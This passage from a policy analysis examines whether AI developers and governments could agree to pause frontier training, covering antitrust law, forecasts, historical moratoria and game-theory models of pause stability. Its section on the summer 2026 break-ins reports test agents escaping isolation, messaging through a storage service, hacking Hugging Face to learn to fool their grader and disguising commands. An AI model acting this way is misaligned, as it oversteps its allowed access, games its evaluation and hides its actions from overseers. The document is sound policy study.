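| Agency guidance or a letter approving a specific plan | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | Yes, while the agency keeps to it | Not binding on courts |
| Exemption for joint pauses | Congress | Yes | Depends on the wording |
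| Law that requires a pause | Congress | Yes | Largely, because companies would be obeying the law |

Felstead calls the last of these the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A company that stops because a statute requires it to has not conspired with anyone. An exemption was still an open question on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection. American legislation would not settle the matter abroad. The European Union's top antitrust official says competition reduces the risks of AI, according to a Law360 headline, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

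### From words to odds

A company risks very little by offering to stop if everyone else does while no system exists to verify a pause. Willing companies will make the offer, but so will many unwilling ones that want to look responsible. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company would really stop under a verified agreement. If 90% of willing companies and 60% of unwilling ones would make such an offer, hearing it should raise the observer's estimate only to 50%.

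Statements deserve more weight when they could hurt whoever makes them. OpenAI gave its rivals useful information when it published its perplexity figures, and Anthropic has asked for a law that would let an agency block its own training. But critics such as Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere suspect that the large companies want rules that suit them, so their support for regulation doesn't prove that they would make sacrifices. It would be much better evidence if a company accepted a specific limit that it was about to reach and that an inspector would enforce.

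A joint halt also requires every developer to agree at the same time. If five American developers each had an 80% chance of accepting the same terms, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would accept would be 33%. The actual chance could be much higher, because their decisions are surely linked, with each more willing to join if the others do. But that link also means one developer's firm refusal could prevent an agreement, a risk Altman acknowledged when he told his staff that some labs might not agree.

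These statements are better evidence of the terms each party wants than of how likely a pause is. Anthropic wants verification and rivals that stop under the same conditions. OpenAI wants shared limits tied to progress in monitoring. Trump wants to keep the lead over China, and Chinese state media object to rules written without China. For American companies, a law that stops training at a capability threshold would meet Anthropic's and OpenAI's demands and avoid most of the antitrust problem, but it would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The demands of Washington and Beijing conflict more directly, because a freeze that preserves the American lead also keeps China behind.

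## Events that could trigger a halt, and what earlier moratoria show

A shock may change what leaders will accept. Supporters of a halt often hope for a "warning shot", an event that reveals a danger without causing the worst harm. Several such events happened in 2026.

### Five kinds of trigger

**A disaster with many deaths** is the most obvious trigger for a halt. Public anger could push a government to order its developers to stop, and other governments might join for fear of the same disaster at home. But investigators would first have to trace the deaths to AI. Even then, if terrorists had used a chatbot to make a pathogen, politicians might restrict the chatbot and tighten laboratory security without limiting training.

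**An AI acting outside its developer's control** may alarm people without killing anyone. The developer can usually shut the system down and fix the fault, so the incident may end there. Such an incident leads to a wider halt only if people conclude that the fault comes from how every developer trains its models.

**A measured capability threshold** could trigger a halt without a shock, because the parties would agree in advance on a test and the result at which they would stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed versions of this. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion piece from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, considers a threshold the strongest form of the pause proposal but still expects rivalry to defeat it. It argues that Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, and that Beijing would not stop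 while American firms led.

**Evidence that AI is rapidly building better AI** is mostly held privately by the companies. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of Anthropic's doubled pace, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such evidence gives rivals a reason to stop together, since AI could soon advance faster than anyone can respond, but it also discourages each of them from stopping alone, because a small lead could quickly become a large one.

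**A theft or military crisis between states** could frighten both sides into an agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had this effect, and within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A theft of AI technology seems more likely to lead to tighter security than to an agreement.

The US government responded within a month to a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around the chipmaker Nvidia, but it acted to protect the American lead. The scandal broke on October 29, 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department acted on November 16 against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies a week later.

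### Four earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before.

| Moratorium | Trigger | Parties | Planned length | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fear that bacteria carrying spliced genes could spread disease | Molecular biologists, after a public letter from 11 colleagues | Until an international conference | About 7 months | The Asilomar conference replaced it with safety rules |
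| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Radioactive fallout and public protest | United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | One year at first for the US and Britain | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| H5N1 transmission research, 2012–13 | Two laboratories made bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets | 39 influenza researchers | 60 days | One year | Researchers resumed in countries that had settled their safety rules |
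| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories | The US government and laboratories it funded | Until a policy review ended | 38 months | The government adopted a new review process for such projects |

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The 2014 pause covered such research on influenza, SARS and MERS.

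The bird flu pause lasted six times as long as planned, and the nuclear test moratorium nearly three times. Researchers were waiting for safety rules and governments for a treaty, and each took longer than expected. An AI pause tied to a condition could overrun in the same way. The table can't show how likely a halt is, because it includes only cases in which one happened, and most risky technologies have developed without one.

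Participants in the three biology pauses gave up little compared with what a halt on a profitable technology would require. No recombinant DNA industry existed in 1974, and Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, opened two years later. Biologists also depended on funders and journals that could punish anyone who broke a pause. Research on bird flu transmission was such a small field that 39 people could speak for most of it. In 2014 the US government only had to withhold its own money. AI developers pay for training mostly with private capital and revenue, so a government would have to ban the training to stop it.

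Homeland Security News Wire credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but warns that "commercial rivals rarely hold back" and that AI is in a gold rush.

The nuclear moratorium is the closest parallel for states, because the parties were military rivals that distrusted each other. But no company was selling nuclear tests, and a large explosion is much easier to detect than a training run. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests.

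The moratorium also had major gaps. It covered tests but not production, and the American stockpile roughly tripled while it lasted. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, so it must have been preparing while the moratorium still held. The United States answered with an underground test two weeks later but did not start its next atmospheric series until April 1962, so the Soviet Union gained several months by preparing in secret.

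Governments also coordinated a halt on a profitable product when they grounded the Boeing 737 Max, which Homeland Security News Wire uses as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. The plane kept flying after its first crash killed 189 people in October 2018. After a second crash killed 157 in March 2019, China grounded it within a day and the United States two days later. American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. But the halt covered one model from one company, and airlines could fly other planes. A halt on frontier training would stop the most important product of every leading developer at once.

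### The break-ins of summer 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example so far of AI acting outside its developer's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that it happened while the company was testing whether its models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way onto the internet and used an internal storage service as a message board.

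METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Between July 11 and 13 the agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most had already found the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated grader would also check how they got them. So they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to fool the grader, which did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

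In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and forbade internet access. The company's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, and OpenAI took another day to connect the activity to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. If even the developer can miss warning signs, a halt that begins only after a known loss of control could begin weeks late.

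Other developers soon reported breaches, according to a KTVU timeline. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations. Meta said on August 5 that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test run by an outside security firm. Google disclosed on September 18, only after a *Wall Street Journal* inquiry, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In late September the research lab Transluce reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website but said it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents.

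The break-ins changed practice most at OpenAI, which paused some training, quarantined the model mainly responsible, and set clearer rules on who can stop a run. Anthropic also paused some training, but KTVU mentions no pause at Meta or Google.

Four large developers had similar failures within a few months. This could have given them a shared reason to stop, but each treated its own case as a problem with test conditions. That diagnosis is partly right, since OpenAI found that its normal product safeguards reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorized messages became more common during one of the model's training runs, which better test conditions alone would not fix.

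### What Washington did

Within days, on July 23, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and monitored the situation.

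The Frontier Act, also from July, comes closer to granting a power to halt training. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to consider AI legislation in the summer, but on July 29 it postponed the session to September because senators could not agree (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*). By September 29 the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and the committee would not act before the November election.

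In mid-September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to move faster on AI guardrails, warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House left for its election recess a day early.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, witnesses described how AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, asked why companies shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause. Such liability would make accidents more expensive for companies but wouldn't require them to pause training.

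The election strengthened supporters of regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. These results reflect worries about electricity and land as well as AI safety, so they don't show majority support for a training halt.

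Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If Trump vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, an override would therefore need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

### Why the break-ins did not stop the field

The harm was small. Nobody died, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. The incidents also had less drastic remedies than a halt, such as better isolation, closer monitoring and outside audits, so a politician could take the break-ins very seriously and still see no need to stop training.

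There was also no procedure for halting training at every company. The companies had not agreed on a trigger or an inspector, and no federal statute gave an official clear authority over a training run. A joint halt would therefore have required a new law or agreement, while each company could fix its own systems within weeks. A pause by American companies alone would also have faced the objection that Chinese developers would keep training.

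The US government may have acted more forcefully in June. According to an opinion piece from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models over a vulnerability, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. An opinion piece is weak evidence for such a major step. If the account is right, it shows that the government could quickly stop the use of a model, but not that it could or would stop training.

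### Conditional odds

In a pair of conditional forecasts on Metaculus, 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability if a large language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. To pass such a test, a model has to copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and get around obstacles without human help.

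Passing the test would have tripled the odds of a pause, yet forecasters still put the chance of one at only 3%. The pause question also seems to have been very broad. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any model after detecting dangerous capabilities. A pause by one company would have counted, so the odds of a coordinated halt must have been even lower.

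No model passed in time, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast and nobody can check it. Metaculus' *Will an LLM pass an ARA evaluation before 2025?* (2023) shows a closing forecast of 1% that a model would pass, mostly because little time was left. The community's baseline score of 71.8 corresponds to an average forecast of roughly 18% over the life of the question. If the conditional odds are also closing figures, they describe a case in which a developer would have had only days to react.

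OpenAI's pause in August 2026 might well have counted under the broad wording, because the company was also worried about its next model's hacking abilities. The pause came about 20 months after the deadline, so it doesn't prove the forecasters wrong. But OpenAI did stop some training over a danger it had found, though no model had publicly passed a formal replication test.

A Manifold question, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, set a stricter standard by requiring one event to make more than two major AI developers sharply change direction and put much more effort into alignment. Traders gave this an 18% chance in December 2025. The Hugging Face break-in clearly changed OpenAI's priorities, but the case for two other companies is weaker, since even Anthropic did not link its delayed training run to a specific incident. The rules also exclude the combined effect of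 several smaller events, which may best describe what happened in 2026.

### From alarm to agreement

In research on AI agreements, a "risk awareness moment" is the point at which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme countermeasures possible, though not inevitable. The concern can be among the public, company leaders or policymakers. A speech, a study or years of small incidents could bring about such a moment, so it does not require a single dramatic event.

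Forecasts from 2023 put the chance that a treaty between the United States and China against dangerous training runs, with inspections, would need a risk awareness moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries at about 90%. They put the chance that it would also need one among the public at about 60%. One country could be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

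If both countries had such moments and advocates pushed hard, the chance of serious negotiations would be about 40%. This combines a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted with a 70% chance that China would then negotiate. A signed agreement would take about four years from the moment of alarm, with a 90% range of two to eight years. A more optimistic estimate is one to two years, plus 6 to 12 months before inspections worked properly. All these estimates rest largely on personal judgment.

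The earlier moratoria fit this pattern fairly well. The bird flu and gain-of-function pauses began about four months after the events that prompted them, but each involved only one profession or one government. The nuclear powers took more than four and a half years to stop testing after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in March 1954. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in November 1958 and did not sign a treaty until 1963.

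It is debatable whether the United States had a risk awareness moment in 2026, though the public may have reached one before the government did. A September poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Senators and incoming House members had proposed measures as extreme as a permanent ban on superintelligence. But Congress had not agreed on the core of a much milder bill, and the president opposed anything that might hold the industry back.

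The concept can't settle this because it has no measurable threshold. If no action follows a scare, a defender can always say that the real moment has not arrived. Suppose both countries reached that moment in September 2026, although there is much less evidence of alarm in China. On the four-year estimate, they would sign in late 2030, with a range of 2028 to 2034. That is a very long time in this field, because one leading company doubled its pace in a single year.

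### Whether only a disaster would be enough

Many people doubt that anything short of a disaster would produce a halt, and the events of 2026 support them. AI agents attacked outside companies, industry leaders called for slower progress and AI became a major election issue, yet no government halted frontier training. The 737 Max also supports this pessimism, because a profitable plane stayed in service even after a crash that killed 189 people. Shapira holds a more hopeful version of the view, predicting that an "AI Chernobyl" would scare Trump and Xi into an immediate pause.

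The biology moratoria suggest that a halt may not require a disaster, since none of them followed one with many deaths. Researchers stopped recombinant DNA work over a danger that was still hypothetical. A better example for AI is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. As with AI, the product was profitable, and the evidence against it had built up over more than a decade. But manufacturers could develop substitutes and keep selling. AI developers have no obvious substitute for a better model, so gradual evidence would have to be stronger to persuade them.

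Gradual pressure is already having some effect. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill. His public warning apparently moved senators more than the break-ins did, although he quit only weeks after them and they probably made his warning more credible.

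In early December a group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that once resistance to regulation breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". The freeze movement won a nonbinding resolution in the House in 1983 but never a freeze. A treaty that removed a whole class of missiles came in 1987, after a change of leadership in Moscow.

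A disaster might not bring a halt. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union restarted the plant's other reactors, and the last of them ran until 2000. Italy gave up nuclear power, while France kept building reactors. An AI disaster could divide governments in the same way, especially if each blamed another country's developers.

An alarming event could also speed up the race. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded within months by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. A devastating AI-enabled cyberattack could have the same effect, because the victims would want stronger AI to defend themselves. OpenAI already says that defenders must prepare for attackers that work faster and at a larger scale than humans.

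Waiting for a disaster is also risky because the warning may come too late or not at all. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research studied, agents disguised a command they ran. They were trying to fool the automated grader, but the same trick could mislead a human investigator. More capable agents may hide their actions better, so a loss of control could become harder to notice as it becomes more dangerous.

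The response to a disaster probably depends on the laws and plans already in place. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 Max within days because they had the legal power to do so and a standard procedure for returning a plane to service. The Frontier Act would give the commerce secretary a comparable power over American developers. Lau and colleagues report that one of its two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was revising the bill in November and might advance it without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. A halt that included China would still need an agreement, which diplomats could draft before a disaster made both governments willing to sign it.

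## A formal model of how long an agreement holds

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two governments that agree to a pause would keep wanting to obey it. Gan finds that a pause can become harder to keep even while both countries comply and the gap between them stays the same. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In the paper's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

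### How fast a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower, which could stand for the United States and China. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine-learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's rate of progress is

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is the leader's total computing power, *x* is the share it spends on making models more capable, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with models of capability *F*. Gan assumes that *K* doubles every six months. Because of the square root, four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so research at a given capability doubles in speed once a year. Research is also ten times as productive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. At full speed the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months and spends about 15 of them on the first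 half.

The follower has two sources of progress:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the example, δ is 10.6% a month. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion.

If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it each month as the gap closes. Near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lag. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt. The ratio is 2 when diffusion is about four times own research, and 1 when there is no diffusion.

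However, the 12 months is an input to the calculation. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply. With the same catch-up time and the simpler constant-speed formula, a four-month lag would imply that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lag 58%.

### What each country gains by pausing or cheating

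A joint pause lets both countries continue safety research without losing ground. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months, while a joint pause of 36 months cuts the risk to 2.3%.

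These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale also ends the danger from its rival's program. If both programs run to completion, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

Gan uses a simpler game with milder risks to work out what governments would choose. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. They share control equally if they make the same choice, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

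| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can change the outcome if it exposes a secret program within the response window. The other country then restarts its own program, and the cheater gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because restarting gives that country 1.0, whereas waiting would give it only 0.6.

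### How much monitoring is enough, and who will pay for it

If a cheater has a chance *q* of escaping detection within the response window, cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2*q* on average. Compliance is worth 2.5, so cheating brings no gain as long as *q* is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. To deter cheating, monitors therefore need only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month it would produce about a country that was cheating. The chance that the country escapes detection over a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). To reduce that chance to 68%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so a window half as long needs twice as much monitoring.

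Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and pays 27*m* for monitoring, so it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if that much monitoring is enough to deter cheating, which in the example requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

This kind of deterrence would probably not reassure a cautious government. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

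### Why the window shrinks

Computing power grows sixteenfold over the first 24 months of a pause, so a secret program started then would begin its own research at four times the speed of one started on the first day. Diffusion depends on the capability gap, which has not changed, so it does not speed up. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months to 5.74.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
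|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing is worth 1.0 throughout, and at month 18 cooperation is still worth slightly more. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and by month 24 monitoring would cost each country 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to pay for them.

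An agreement could hold indefinitely if it also froze each country's stock of AI chips. A moratorium on chip production could therefore make a long pause more stable, even if both countries had already stopped all frontier training. Better algorithms could still shorten the time the agreement holds, but Gan's model does not include algorithmic progress during the pause.

Verified safety research also helps. If both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research, the simulated risk over a 36-month joint pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game. This makes cooperation slightly more valuable, shortens the window needed to 5.44 months, and moves the last date to month 25.5.

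If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, which they have through month 31.8. Cooperation would still last the full 36 months planned, because only 4.2 months would then remain and the leader would resume on schedule before a new cheater could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of almost 14 months but have only 12 on the first day, so the agreement cannot start.

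A slow response also shortens the agreement. If a country needs one month to restart training after a finding of cheating, the agreement's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the last date moves to month 10.9. This favors agreements that a country can leave quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements based on verification with agreements that build the rules into each side's chips. When the rules are built into the chips, a country that discovers cheating may first have to disable the restrictions on its own hardware, which gives the cheater more time to build a lead.

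### A follower with equal computing power

The 12-month window depends on the follower making little research progress by itself. In the main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its computing power. That seems very low for China, whose developers Amodei puts 6 to 12 months behind the American frontier. If Chinese research is faster than the example assumes, the window would be shorter than 12 months.

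Gan also considers a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion, but is still six months behind. This follower catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with it can never start at the original cost. One can start at half that cost, but by Gan's equations it would last only about five months.

The result gives Washington a reason to keep its chip controls during a pause, since they slow the follower's own research. Better protection against the theft of ideas would also lengthen the window. Halving the rate of diffusion in the original example raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

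### Assumptions behind the date

None of the payoffs in the game comes from data. Gan chose the values for survival and strategic control, and says no evidence guides them. Gan also chose the monitoring cost and the risks. Other inputs, including the lag and the 18 months of full-speed progress, are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The paper's robustness tests show how much some of these choices matter.

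| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Full-speed progress takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% | 2.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
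| The game uses the simulation's 80% risk from racing | 10.4, and not before 6.1 |
| The game uses a lower simulated risk from racing, 28% | 0.1 |

In the model, the speed of AI progress hardly affects how long an agreement holds, but the growth of computing power and the division of control affect it a great deal. When the leader expects to win more from a race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

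Neither of the risk levels from Gan's simulation, shown in the last two rows, allows cooperation to last 18.9 months, which is a particular problem for the main result. At 28%, racing is not dangerous enough for the countries to pay for much monitoring. At 80%, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

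The saved cost of development matters even more, providing 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. But private companies pay for most frontier training and expect to profit from it, so a government may not see a pause as a saving. If developing and pausing both cost 0.2, Gan's equations require a window of almost 27 months, and the agreement cannot start.

However, the assumed cost of monitoring may be too high. In the example, monitoring costs each country 0.86 on the first day, which is nearly the value assigned to its survival apart from strategic control. Inspectors and audits should cost far less than that. Inspections could do more harm by revealing secrets, but Gan leaves this out of the game.

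Overtaking a paused leader also may not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause. But a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. In this example, being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it for military advantage.

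The game treats each review date separately, so even with the right inputs, 18.9 months would not predict how long a treaty would last. A government that expected cooperation to end in month 19 might start cheating earlier, while the prospect of repeated renewals could encourage governments to keep complying.

### Racing remains an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual compliance can be an equilibrium in Gan's game, but mutual racing always is one. If one country expects the other to advance secretly, pausing risks a payoff of 0.6, while advancing guarantees 1.0 before monitoring costs. The two countries therefore need both enough monitoring and some reason to expect each other to comply.

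Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar result for two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. Of the two strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. If companies can hide new capabilities before releasing them, pacing at intermediate risk is stable only when the delay is below a critical length. A long delay has the same effect as a short response window in Gan's model, because a cheater can gain more before its rival reacts.

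Faster detection does not always make cooperation easier. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a company that stops cannot start again, and each company worries that its rival may never stop. Very slow detection can make endless racing stable. But somewhat faster detection can disrupt a joint stop, because each company prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In an example where each company sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, a joint stop breaks down once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, and becomes viable again only below about 0.56. A pause that lets countries resume avoids some of this problem because stopping first is less risky.

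### A model that puts danger first

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes governments' beliefs about how dangerous superintelligence is. Its co-authors include Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. In the paper's model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives the winner a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control is worth −*C* to each state.

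For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the model gives three ranges for *C*. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, whether that is pausing or racing. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. A government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good would therefore pause even without an agreement or inspectors.

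Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of danger are rising and that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and safety summits, none of which shows how either government values *C*. Their model also leaves out time, monitoring and the growth of computing power, so it cannot be used to estimate how long a moratorium would last.

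In Roussel's model, more danger always makes pausing more attractive, but in Gan's, extreme danger can also undermine an agreement, because a government that is terrified of a race may not respond to cheating by restarting its own program. Threatening economic sanctions, or another penalty that the victim could impose without training more powerful AI, might avoid this problem.

### Managing breakout time

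Negotiators could also choose the response window first and then set the limits to fit it. The limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal were designed this way, to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. A similar plan for AI would restrict models and chips so that a cheater would need two to three years to build AI with dangerous capabilities, such as improving itself without people or helping someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is wide so that governments might still have a year to react if the estimate proved badly wrong.

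Breakout time in this sense measures the distance to a dangerous capability, while Gan's main example measures the distance to the rival's frontier. The Iranian approach therefore also works for equally advanced countries, where a cheater would pull ahead at once. But this breakout time also shrinks as computing power grows. If computing power doubled every six months, a breakout time of 24 months would fall to just under 10 months after two years, according to Gan's equation for equal rivals.

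To keep the breakout time constant, the parties would have to limit their chips or lower the permitted level of capability. A tighter limit on chips could allow more capable models. In the strictest version, companies would have to delete the weights of their most powerful models. That could give inspectors more time, but it would make the agreement much harder to sign, because American companies would lose products they already sell.

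A long breakout time cannot keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

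## Proposed agreements, their length and their exit conditions

The governments in Gan's model decide at each review whether a pause is still worth keeping. Drafters of a real agreement have to settle much more in advance, including what would end it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and a set of options for US law in August. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which relies on chips that cannot train new models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a training limit like MIRI's and asks how it should end.

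| Design | What stops | Who joins | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research toward superintelligence | The US and China, then nearly all states | Possibly decades | Leaders judge that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Plan A | Frontier development, at the level of top human experts | The US and China | Five years | A restart in 2040 |
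| First US option | All improvement of frontier models | American companies, by law | No set length | New rules that let training resume |
| Hardwired pause | Production of training chips, and frontier training | The US and China, ideally others | About a decade, or more | Governments decide to resume, or cheaper training makes the pause unenforceable |
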